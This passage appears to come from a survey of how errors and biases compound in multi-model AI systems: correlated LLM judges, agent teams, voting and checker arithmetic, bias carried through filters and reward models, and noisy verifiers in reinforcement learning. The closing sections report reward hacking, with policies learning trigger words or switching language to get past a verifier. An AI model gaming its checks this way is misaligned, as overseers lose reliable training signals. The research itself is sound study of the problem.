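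Newer models have not become more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92 per cent accuracy on one set of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority was right 93.3 per cent of the time, only about 1.3 points above their average. On a set of safety comparisons, the majority did worse than the average judge, scoring 68.0 per cent against 71.

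Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels, since every judge that correctly assesses a mislabelled pair is marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10 per cent of the labels at random and found little effect on the correlation among ten weaker, open-weight judges. But those judges disagreed with the labels on about 37 per cent of pairs, compared with only 8 per cent for the three frontier judges, so a few bad labels could account for much more of the frontier judges' shared error.

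In this experiment, mixing strong and weak models made the errors more independent, but choosing models from different companies didn't. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 on the same 400 pairs. The added judges made many more errors, though, and the mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, less often than the three frontier judges from different companies.

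A cheaper option is to run one agent several times and vote over the results. This works only if the agent's failures vary between runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with a score called outcome consistency. For one task with success rate p, it is

(2p − 1)²

and the overall score is the average across tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If it always fails on the same fifth of its tasks, its consistency is 1 and voting achieves nothing. If it has an 80 per cent chance on every task, its consistency is 0.36 and a vote of three raises its accuracy to 89.6 per cent.

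### Teams that divide the work

Many systems use several agents to divide the work rather than to vote. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without voting or comparing them.
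- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns the work, checks the results and combines them.
- **Decentralised:** the agents debate with each other and try to reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, and the agents also exchange some messages directly.

The results depended heavily on the task. The changes below are relative to a single agent's success rate.

| Arrangement | Financial analysis (%) | Sequential planning (%) |
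|---|---|---|
| Independent | +57 | −70.0 |
| Centralised | +80.8 | −50.3 |
| Decentralised | +74.5 | −41.5 |
| Hybrid | +73.1 | −39.1 |

Centralised teams raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, while independent teams lowered the success rate on planning from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent.

Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings. The independent teams gained 57 per cent even though their agents could not correct each other, so most of the benefit probably came from covering more material rather than from removing errors.

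The planning tasks required agents to make objects in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps. It looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the job of checking an inventory that everyone could already see. Teams and single agents had the same total amount of computing, so this coordination left less computing for the task.

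Teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average across all six benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, on software repair and command-line tasks, used only 20 tasks per configuration. Each result on those two was typically uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, which is too much to rank the arrangements for any one model.

### What the "error amplification" figures measure

In this study's best-known figures, independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams only 4.4-fold. Readers can easily take this to mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. The paper's introduction encourages that reading by describing individual mistakes that "cascade to the final output".

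The figures can't be ratios of failure rates. Single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks on average, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900 per cent. Kim, Gu and colleagues define this "trace-level" amplification as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the tokens in records of the agents' runs. They define a separate task-level measure:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

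They put this at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the paper give slightly lower values.

| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Ratio of average failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 1.03 |

So independent teams failed about a fifth more often than single agents, and the other arrangements failed about as often as single agents did. The trace-level figures are also hard to interpret. Independent agents have by far the highest trace-level score, even though they never communicate and the paper classifies none of their errors as coordination failures.

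That score also did little to explain which systems succeeded. In a regression that included the other coordination measures, its main effect was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.658). The full regression explained about 37 per cent of the variation in success rates among held-out configurations (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler regression, using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached an R² of 0.360.

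Kim, Gu and colleagues stress that the full model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out configurations. It did less well in a web-browsing test with three newer language models, where it wrongly predicted each time that hybrid teams would be best.

The paper advises that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This may be a useful rule of thumb, but the statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. Under a stricter test, the term for shrinking returns from extra agents was not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The test did support the expected result that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better.

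### A checker makes mistakes too

The step that combines several answers can fail as well. A program that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers may miscount a vote in which every model was right. If the voting step fails with probability v, and the majority would otherwise be wrong with probability m, then Tunctürk and colleagues give the system's error rate as

v + (1 − v)m

For the three components that were each right 90 per cent of the time, m is 2.8 per cent. If v is 5 per cent, the error rate is 7.7 per cent, and if v is 7.4 per cent, the vote is no better than one component. Adding more voters can't bring the error rate below v.

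They applied this formula to a system that reads web pages about chemicals and lists the official hazard codes. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model each processed nine chemicals ten times. On chemicals with more than one code, GPT-5-mini failed on 0 of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7 of 69 and the Qwen model on 30 of 70. Their vote failed on 1 of 70.

Tunctürk and colleagues calculated a range of failure rates for each system to reflect different starting assumptions. With a nearly perfect voting step, the range was 3.6 to 6.2 per cent for the vote, 0.1 to 3.6 per cent for GPT-5-mini alone and 8.2 to 12.6 per cent for Gemini alone. If the voting step failed 5 per cent of the time, the vote's range would rise to 8.3 to 10.8 per cent, similar to Gemini's. The evidence is thin because repeated runs on one chemical are not independent tests. When the calculation counted each chemical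 only once, the ranges became too wide to show whether the vote or the best model failed less often.

Voting needs answers that a program can match, so for reports and plans developers often use a checker instead. The effect of a checker depends on three numbers:

- e, the error rate before the check
- d, the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the checker flags
- f, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right outputs that it flags

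If the system withholds everything the checker flags, the error rate among the remaining outputs is

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a checker that flags 80 per cent of wrong outputs (d) and 5 per cent of right ones (f) will flag 80 wrong outputs and 45 right ones. Of the 875 that pass, 20 are wrong, or 2.3 per cent. More than a third of the 125 withheld outputs are right.

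If the system revises flagged outputs instead, the result also depends on how good the revisions are. Let c be the chance that a revision fixes a wrong output and h the chance that it spoils a right one. The new error rate is

e − e·d·c + (1 − e)·f·h

With c at 50 per cent and h at 20 per cent, the revisions fix 40 outputs and spoil 9, so the error rate falls from 10 to 6.9 per cent. But if only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong initially, the same checker would fix 4 and spoil about 10, raising the error rate from 1 to 1.6 per cent.

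The two-state model of a chain also applies to a checker, which acts as one more stage. The checker's recovery rate is d·c, here 0.4, and its fresh error rate is f·h, here 0.01. Repeating the check would move the error rate towards 0.01/0.41, or 2.4 per cent, so a checker can lower the error rate of a component that starts above that level and raise the rate of one that starts below it.

The calculation also assumes that the detection rate applies to the component's actual errors. A checker that shares the component's blind spots will miss many of them, even if it catches artificial errors in a test. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own, so it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

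Few studies report how often checking corrects wrong answers or spoils right ones, but Sakib and Das (2026) report both in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*. Two small models from 2024, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answered multiple-choice questions separately, then read each other's reasoning and revised their answers. On 58 cybersecurity questions, Phi-3 corrected 20 of its 23 wrong answers (87 per cent) and changed 1 of its 35 right answers to a wrong one (3 per cent).

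Phi-3 may have made much of this gain simply by adopting Gemma-2's answers, since Gemma-2 had scored 87.9 per cent on its own and Phi-3 only 60.3. Phi-3's revised score of 93.1 per cent was only three questions higher than Gemma-2's. On networking questions, Gemma-2 fell from 90.8 per cent to 89.8 after reading Phi-3's reasoning, which is the kind of loss to expect from the arithmetic when a component has few errors left to fix.

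Sakib and Das also propose comparing the two models' reasoning while the system runs and treating a large difference as a warning. This could reveal errors that only one model makes. But two models with the same blind spot may well reason alike, in which case the comparison would give no warning.

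## How systematic bias passes through a chain

Repeated runs and votes can't remove a bias that every component shares, such as a speech recogniser's trouble with one dialect. Suppose a filter for abusive comments wrongly rejects 2 per cent of acceptable comments from most users and 20 per cent from speakers of one dialect. Testing the filter on more comments estimates the two rates more precisely but doesn't narrow the gap between them.

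Average accuracy can hide the difference. If dialect speakers write 5 per cent of the acceptable comments, the filter wrongly rejects 2.9 per cent of them overall. Another filter that wrongly rejects 3 per cent of acceptable comments from every group has a slightly worse average, so a developer who compares averages would choose the biased filter.

### Two filters in a row

Developers often pass web text through several filters before training a model on it. Suppose each of two filters wrongly rejects 5 per cent of acceptable texts from group A and 10 per cent from group B. The combined error rate for each group depends on whether the filters err on the same texts and whether a text must pass both filters or only one.

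| Rule | Group A kept (%) | Group B kept (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Both must accept, independent errors | 90.25 | 81 | 9.25 |
| Both must accept, errors on the same texts | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| Either may accept, independent errors | 99.75 | 99 | 0.75 |

With independent errors and two required acceptances, the gap nearly doubles:

0.95² − 0.90² = (0.95 − 0.90) · (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.05 · 1.85 = 0.0925

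One wrong rejection is enough to remove a text, so independent errors do harm here, although they help in a vote. With ten such filters, 60 per cent of group A's texts would survive but only 35 per cent of group B's. If a dataset started with equal numbers from each group, group B's share would fall to 37 per cent.

Rechecking rejected texts with another filter narrows the gap, but it also lets through more abusive texts. Rechecking does not help if the filters err on the same texts.

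Equal error rates don't guarantee equal outcomes either. Suppose both filters wrongly reject 10 per cent of texts from each group, but they err on the same texts in group A and independently in group B. Then 90 per cent of group A's texts pass both filters and only 81 per cent of group B's do, although auditing either filter alone would show no difference between the groups.

### Fair components in an unfair system

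Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, studied this problem in general. They mainly used a standard called individual fairness, which requires people who are similar for the purposes of a task to have similar chances of a good outcome. For two people u and v, it requires

|P(u accepted) − P(v accepted)| ≤ D(u, v)

where D(u, v) measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the task. If two people are equally qualified for a job, D is zero and their chances must be equal.

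One of their constructions has two advertisers competing for a single slot on a web page. Suppose Ana and Beth are equally qualified for a job, and the job advertiser bids for each of them with probability 0.6. A household goods advertiser bids for Ana with probability 0.5 and for Beth with probability 0.1, which is fair for that task because Ana is much more likely to buy. If the household advertiser wins whenever both bid, the chances of seeing the job advert are

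- Ana: (1 − 0.5) · 0.6 = 0.30
- Beth: (1 − 0.1) · 0.6 = 0.54

Both advertisers behave fairly, yet Ana is much less likely to see the job ad. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks, except in trivial cases, there are fair classifiers that produce unfair results when combined, whatever rule decides between competing bids. The theorem doesn't show how common this is, but Dwork and Ilvento cite observational research that found the effect in real advertising.

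They also suggest the simple remedy of choosing one advertiser at random and running only that advertiser's classifier. If the advertisers are equally likely to be chosen, each woman sees the job advert with probability 0.30. In this example, the remedy doesn't improve Ana's chance of seeing the advert, but it lowers Beth's and leaves the slot empty more often.

Group averages can also mislead. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in one group has a 75 per cent chance of acceptance, while half of the other group is certain of acceptance and half has a 50 per cent chance, so both groups average 75 per cent. But if people get two independent tries and need one acceptance, 93.75 per cent of the first group succeed and 87.5 per cent of the second. Dwork and Ilvento regard this gap as something of a technicality, because everyone's chances have moved closer together. If people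 need both acceptances, as with the two filters, the second group does better, with 62.5 per cent succeeding against 56.25 per cent of the first, and individuals' chances move further apart.

Correcting an average difference between two groups can leave a subgroup at a disadvantage. Suppose the job advertiser notices that too few women see its advert and bids more for all women. It may then reach men and women at equal average rates by showing the advert to more women without children, while the household advertiser still outbids it for mothers. The job advertiser may have no data on who is a parent, in which case it could not detect this.

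### From training text to language model to classifier

Bias can also accumulate over successive stages of training. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained copies of the language model RoBERTa on left-leaning or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. They then fine-tuned each copy on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. Only the partisan text differed, so it is the likely cause of any consistent difference between the classifiers.

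The training text changed the language model's apparent politics. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score on the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements, from 2.97 on the authoritarian side to 3.03 on the libertarian side. The scale runs to 10 in each direction. Most of the other shifts were much smaller.

On one hate speech dataset, the four classifiers' accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, ranged from 88.3 to 88.8 per cent. Their scores for hate speech against particular groups varied more.

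| Partisan text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

The classifiers built on left-leaning text were 1 to 2 points better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues report the opposite pattern for dominant groups, but the evidence is mixed. Classifiers built on right-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against white people, but the one built on right-leaning Reddit posts scored worst for men. Feng and colleagues also give no margins of error for the group scores. When detecting misinformation, the classifiers were stricter with outlets whose political leaning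 was opposite to that of the text they were built on than with outlets that shared it.

Combining models with different leanings raised accuracy on the same hate speech dataset from 88.8 per cent for the best single model to 90.2, and on misinformation from 88.6 to 90.9. The combined models were compared only with single models, though, and combining models with the same leaning might also have raised accuracy.

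Feng and colleagues chose partisan text deliberately. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the data that developers of three open models had actually used. For every right-leaning document, there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning ones in the data for initial training, and 4.5 and 6.3 in two sets for later stages. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the stances in the data correlated with those in the models' answers at 0.88.

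The correlation is based on only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues didn't retrain any models on altered data. The counts are also uncertain, because the two LLMs that labelled the documents may be biased themselves. In a test on news articles, they correctly labelled 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, which suggests that the true imbalance could be larger. But well over 90 per cent of the training documents were neutral, so even a low rate of mislabelling them could distort the ratio in either direction.

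A political imbalance may also affect tasks that seem unrelated to politics. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) tested ten LLMs on party texts in 37 languages. The models had higher perplexity on texts from far-right and nationalist parties than on those from social-democratic parties, meaning that they predicted the former less well. Perplexity also correlated with translation quality, so a chain that translates speeches before summarising them might represent some parties less accurately than others. Instruction-tuned models showed nearly the same pattern as their base models, so Lerner and Yvon attribute the pattern to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

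A model's score on a political questionnaire poorly predicts such effects. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass to eight models in 14 languages, with 300 variations of wording, format and other conditions. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all changed the scores considerably. A model that answers at random scores in the centre, so its results can be mistaken for moderate views.

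Debevc and colleagues also had the models detect hate speech while adopting political personas. The personas mattered less than the model's size or the group targeted. This is compatible with the earlier RoBERTa results, where even partisan training changed most group scores by only a few points, although training changes a model's weights and a persona prompt doesn't.

### Whether fine-tuning overwrites the bias

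Given those small differences, the upstream model might hardly matter once a developer has fine-tuned it for a task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa on two tasks, predicting people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed and detecting toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the model, applied a method for reducing bias, or replaced its weights with random ones to remove the effects of pretraining.

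These changes had little effect on bias after fine-tuning. The classifier correctly identified surgeons about 1.3 times as often when their biographies had originally used "he" rather than "she", no matter how much the researchers had reduced the upstream bias. Across occupations, the biases of classifiers with and without pretraining correlated at 0.93. On the toxicity task the correlation was 0.64. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias on that task, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing the word "gay", did not shrink.

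The fine-tuning data explained much more than upstream bias did. In a regression on the biographies, a 10 per cent increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 per cent increase in the classifier's success rate on "she" biographies relative to "he" biographies. A large reduction in upstream bias was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent.

Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data, but this barely changed the pretrained model's bias. They suggest that these counts are only a rough indicator of bias in the data, since removing some biographies doesn't alter how the others describe men and women. Balancing sometimes helped models without pretraining, so pretraining still had some influence.

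*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) had already reported evidence that reducing bias in an upstream model could have a lasting effect. It fine-tuned models to reduce bias, then fine-tuned them again on a new task without that objective. Steed and colleagues consider its findings consistent with their own because the bias reduction was itself a form of fine-tuning.

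More recent work suggests that upstream bias matters more when developers adapt a model by prompting it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four LLMs on sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people with different occupations. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They measured this from the model's word probabilities, and again when they prompted it with multiple-choice questions. The two sets of biases correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

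A high correlation is unsurprising when the weights are identical, and Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim. The size of the bias can also change even when the correlation is high. When Llama 3 8B received a few worked examples, its average bias fell from 27.7 to 5.6 per cent on sentences whose grammar settled the answer, but stayed at about 46 per cent on ambiguous sentences. Prompting seems to have helped the model use evidence in the sentence, but it didn't weaken the stereotype where there was no such evidence. None of the prompts designed to reduce bias worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

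Sivakumar and colleagues think that earlier studies disagreed partly because they used different measures of bias before and after adaptation. The method of adaptation probably matters too. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of biographies can overwrite much of what a model learned earlier, while a prompt with three examples changes none of its weights. The results of Steed and colleagues therefore offer little reassurance to a developer who builds each component of a chain by prompting an LLM.

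### Biased scores as training signals

A biased classifier can do further damage if developers use its scores to train another model. Toxicity classifiers are an early example. Many Black people in the United States and Canada speak African American Language (AAL), which has its own grammar and pronunciation. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites 2019 research by Maarten Sap and colleagues showing that toxicity classifiers were more likely to label tweets in AAL as offensive.

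In 2021, teams led by Albert Xu and Johannes Welbl reported that detoxifying language models made them worse at handling minority dialects. If a classifier wrongly flags harmless text in a dialect, the model becomes less useful to the dialect's speakers, whether the classifier is used to filter that text out of the training data or to steer the model's output away from the dialect.

Mire and colleagues looked for a similar bias in 17 reward models. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used fixed rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAL. The models chose the better answer less often in AAL, by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?",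 but scored the answer with the PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

On the translated texts, all 17 reward models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream white English, even when the prompt was in AAL. The translations may partly explain this. One translated answer contains "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model could easily treat as a typing error. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two had no significant preference. Those texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they aren't a fair test of reward models either. The drop in accuracy is some evidence that AAL speakers get poorer service, but showing that reward models generally prefer mainstream English would require a test with natural AAL prompts and answers.

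Even a slight preference of this kind could have a strong effect in training. For example, a reward model might score four equally good answers to one prompt, two in AAL and two in mainstream English, and deduct the same small amount from both AAL answers. GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group, so the AAL answers would get an advantage of −1 and the others +1, however small the deduction. Real answers also differ in quality, which weakens this effect. But those differences favour different dialects on different prompts, while the deduction always favours mainstream English.

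Preference data is only one source of bias in a reward model. Reward models can favour longer answers, and they can also inherit values from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores the models gave to possible one-word answers.

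The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. In one pair of models from the same developer, with the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for Llama and "Love" for Gemma. Even so, the Llama models' ten highest-scoring words included more about relationships than about achievement.

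The language models had the same difference in their word probabilities before being trained as reward models. To test whether preference data would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models with identical settings and data. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Larger datasets narrowed it further, and in their experiments it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more to offset the difference. That much data did not close the gap between either model and a reward model built on Qwen. A Llama and Gemma pair from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 preferences, though that team's training method may have preserved more of the original models.

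An inherited bias can add to one that the policy already has. Under the RLHF objective with a KL penalty, the ideal result of training is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the policy starts out twice as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love", and the reward model scores "Freedom" higher by 0.69β. The exponential doubles the ratio to four to one. If the reward model favoured "Love" by the same amount, the two answers would become equally likely. A developer who builds the policy and the reward model from the same base model therefore risks strengthening the base model's leanings.

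Christian and colleagues measured the scores but didn't train a policy on them. They argue, plausibly, that the differences would carry over to a chatbot. But one-word answers don't show how much the differences would change its advice on, say, whether to leave a job to look after a parent.

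## What wrong marks from a verifier do to training

A verifier's marks are usually just 1 or 0, unlike a reward model's scores, so the effect of wrong marks on a policy is easier to calculate.

### The gap between two acceptance rates

Suppose a verifier accepts right answers with probability TPR (the true-positive rate) and wrong answers with probability FPR (the false-positive rate), and nothing else about an answer affects its mark. A right answer then earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR. Statisticians call the difference Youden's index:

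J = TPR − FPR

If a share s of the policy's answers is right, the average reward over all answers is

s · TPR + (1 − s) · FPR = FPR + sJ

Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above this average and less likely if it is below. The expected reward of a right answer differs from the average by (1 − s)J, and that of a wrong answer by −sJ. When J is positive, training favours right answers. When J is zero, the rewards still vary, but the variation is unrelated to correctness. When J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

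Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same result for GRPO. In large groups, the difference in advantage between right and wrong answers becomes J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by σ changes the speed of learning but not its direction. They conclude that if J is positive, random errors only delay a policy that would otherwise reach full accuracy. One exception is a problem the policy never solves, because training then has no right answer to reinforce.

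To test the effect of wrong marks, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and flipped the verifier's marks at random. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems.

| J | False-positive rate (%) | False-negative rate (%) | Solved after training (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 18.6 | +5.8 |
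| 0.3 | 0 | 70 | 16.0 | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 0 | 14.6 | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 13.4 | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60 | 50 | 0.2 | −12.6 |

The direction of every change fits the theory. The claim that noise only causes delay is still untested, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisier runs were still behind.

False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for late training, but that formula predicts the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false negatives. A better explanation is that most answers were wrong at the beginning of training, so accepting 70 per cent of them added variation unrelated to correctness and increased σ. For the groups of eight used in this experiment, the initial difference in advantage works out about a quarter larger with the false negatives than with the false positives.

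With a KL penalty, wrong marks can lower the final accuracy as well as slow training. Rad and colleagues show that the policy settles where the push from the reward balances the pull towards the reference model. A lower J weakens the push, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy and longer training doesn't recover the loss. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a KL penalty in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, although other training settings may account for part of the loss.

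### A reward with the wrong sign

J reaches its minimum of −1 when every mark is reversed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) reports such a case in a system that learned from human ratings to continue a text in a positive tone. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and together the two changes kept the model's output close to natural language.

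The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop a run that is going wrong, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

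Verifiers with a negative J overall should be rare, but J can be negative on individual problems. If the answer key for a problem is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts the key's wrong one. Training can therefore improve a policy on most problems while teaching it mistakes on others.

Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that replaced answer keys with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 per cent of the keys were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Even the larger loss is surprisingly small, partly because 16.4 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers were in fact right.

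### When most rewarded answers are wrong

A verifier can have a high J and still give most of its rewards to wrong answers if few of the answers it marks are correct. For example, a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 has a J of 0.8. If it marks 1,000 answers and only 50 are correct, it will reward, on average, 45 correct answers and 95 wrong ones.

| Policy's accuracy (%) | Right answers rewarded | Wrong answers rewarded | Rewarded answers that are right (%) |
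|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 80 | 69.2 |
| 2 | 18 | 98 | 15.5 |

At 2 per cent accuracy, a developer who kept the rewarded answers as examples for another model would collect mostly mistakes. Each right answer is nine times as likely to earn a reward as each wrong one, but there are 49 times as many wrong answers. Reinforcement learning still pushes the model in the right direction on average, because J is 0.8 in both rows.

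Many individual updates reinforce wrong answers, which the average does not show. At this accuracy, 85 per cent of groups of eight answers contain no right answer. A perfect verifier would give every answer in such a group a zero, and GRPO would get no training signal from it. The imperfect verifier rewards at least one wrong answer in 57 per cent of these groups, and GRPO then makes that answer more likely.

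These pushes largely cancel out if the verifier accepts different wrong answers each time, but they add up if it keeps accepting the same kind. Harder problems need a stricter verifier. At 2 per cent accuracy, the FPR would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 1.8 per cent for half of the rewarded answers to be right.

### How much random noise a policy can tolerate

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems from the MBPP set. The model's reward was the share of unit tests that its program passed. In their main experiment, they added noise by sometimes reversing the test results for a whole group of answers at once. With no noise, the average reward in two late evaluations was 0.890. It fell by less than 0.01 with noise of up to 20 per cent, by about 0.02 with 30 per cent, and substantially with 40 per cent or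 more.

These results are encouraging, though less precise than they sound. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of 20 per cent noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the evaluation used only 90 problems.

It also mattered whether the errors affected whole groups or individual answers. Reversing the results in 10 per cent of groups gave a final score of 0.883, compared with 0.884 for clean training. Reversing the results of 10 per cent of individual answers gave 0.863. J is 0.8 in both cases, so J alone can't explain the difference.

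Groups in which every answer is right probably account for some of the effect of wrong marks. If noise flips every mark in such a group, the rewards remain equal and GRPO makes no change. If it flips only one, GRPO strongly pushes down the probability of that answer, although it is as good as the rest. Groups with all answers right become more common as the policy improves.

The effect of wrong marks also depends on the model being trained. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with rewards flipped for 40 per cent of questions. It reached 75.9 per cent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when only 30 per cent were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

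Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with LLMs that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. Each figure for the LLM verifiers comes from a single run. Even with the weaker verifier, the policy finished well above its starting score of 0.487, but it fell far short of the score with real tests. In the controlled-noise experiments, the noise was new each time the policy attempted a problem, so there were no consistent errors for the policy to learn to exploit.

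### Errors that a policy can learn to produce

Without the assumption of independence, a high J at the start of training guarantees very little. Rad and colleagues show that when a problem has several kinds of right answer, GRPO concentrates on the one that was most likely at the start. Their mathematics depends only on the rewards, so it should also apply to a wrong answer that the verifier always accepts.

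Suppose the policy gives the right answer 2 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, and the verifier accepts only these two. The FPR is 0.05/0.98, or about 5 per cent, and J is about 0.95. Yet the analysis predicts that the policy will end up giving that wrong answer every time. By then the verifier accepts every wrong answer the policy produces, so J has fallen to zero.

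A real policy uses the same weights for every problem, so a trick that works everywhere, such as including a certain word, may spread much faster than the ability to solve the problems. Egashira and colleagues made models collapse with a verifier that accepted any answer containing "python", and also tried "Certainly". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 0.6 per cent with "python", 64.3 per cent with "Certainly" and 85.6 per cent with a correct verifier. Models could open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly, unlike with the habit that "python" encouraged.

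Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing the trigger. When they repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases, the outcome depended on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how common the phrase was before training.

- Common phrases that usually came with wrong answers led to collapse.
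- Common phrases that usually came with right answers led to a plateau, because the policy soon earned full reward without having to improve further.
- Rare phrases that came with wrong answers tended to die out.
- Rare phrases that came with right answers could spread along with them and also lead to a plateau.

Training can even turn out worse with a verifier that has a lower error rate at the start. One verifier in these experiments accepted any number close enough to the right answer, and training levelled off. Another accepted close numbers only on one side of the right answer, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. Training turned out worse with this second verifier, probably because its rewards pushed the policy towards answers that were consistently wrong in the same direction.

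False negatives did much less damage, even in an extreme test. A verifier that rejected every answer in English began with a false-negative rate near 100 per cent. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, because they could produce right answers that the verifier would accept. A model would learn nothing in a subject where the verifier rejected every answer.

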